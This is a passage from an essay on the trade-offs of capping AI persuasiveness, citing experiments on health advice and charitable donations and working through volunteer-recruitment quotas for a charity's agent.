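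A general limit on persuasion would also affect people whom persuasion helps. A health chatbot may need to persuade someone to see a doctor, and an AI tutor may need to coax a student through ten more equations. The patient and the student benefit from their own effort, so it isn't labor for the AI and there is no reason to ration it.

In Akbulut and colleagues' health experiment, Gemini was less persuasive than it was on finance or public policy, and participants also found it less helpful, less engaging and more repetitive. The researchers suggest that its built-in safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to its instructions. A blunt limit on persuasion might have similar side effects. These didn't matter in the experiment, because Gemini was promoting an invented supplement, but they would matter if they made a real patient stop listening.

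The cost to fundraising is easier to calculate. The effects in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' donation experiment imply that 1,000 conversations with the AI would raise about £213 more than neutral conversations, and 1,000 with professional fundraisers would raise £66 more. If Save the Children had to make its AI no more persuasive than the professionals, it would raise about £147 less per 1,000 conversations. The amounts would probably differ for real donors, because the participants were giving away part of a bonus they had just received. There is also little need for such a limit, since the charity can already count donations.

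Some agents also have to find volunteers. Suppose the bog charity asks its agent to recruit 200 people to plant moss in April. At a helping rate of 2%, the agent would have to ask 10,000 people. With a quota of 50 requests a day, this would take 200 days, and the agent would miss the planting season. The charity could raise the quota to 500 a day for three weeks, apply the higher quota only to people who live near the bog, and keep the ordinary quota for requests about the plan.
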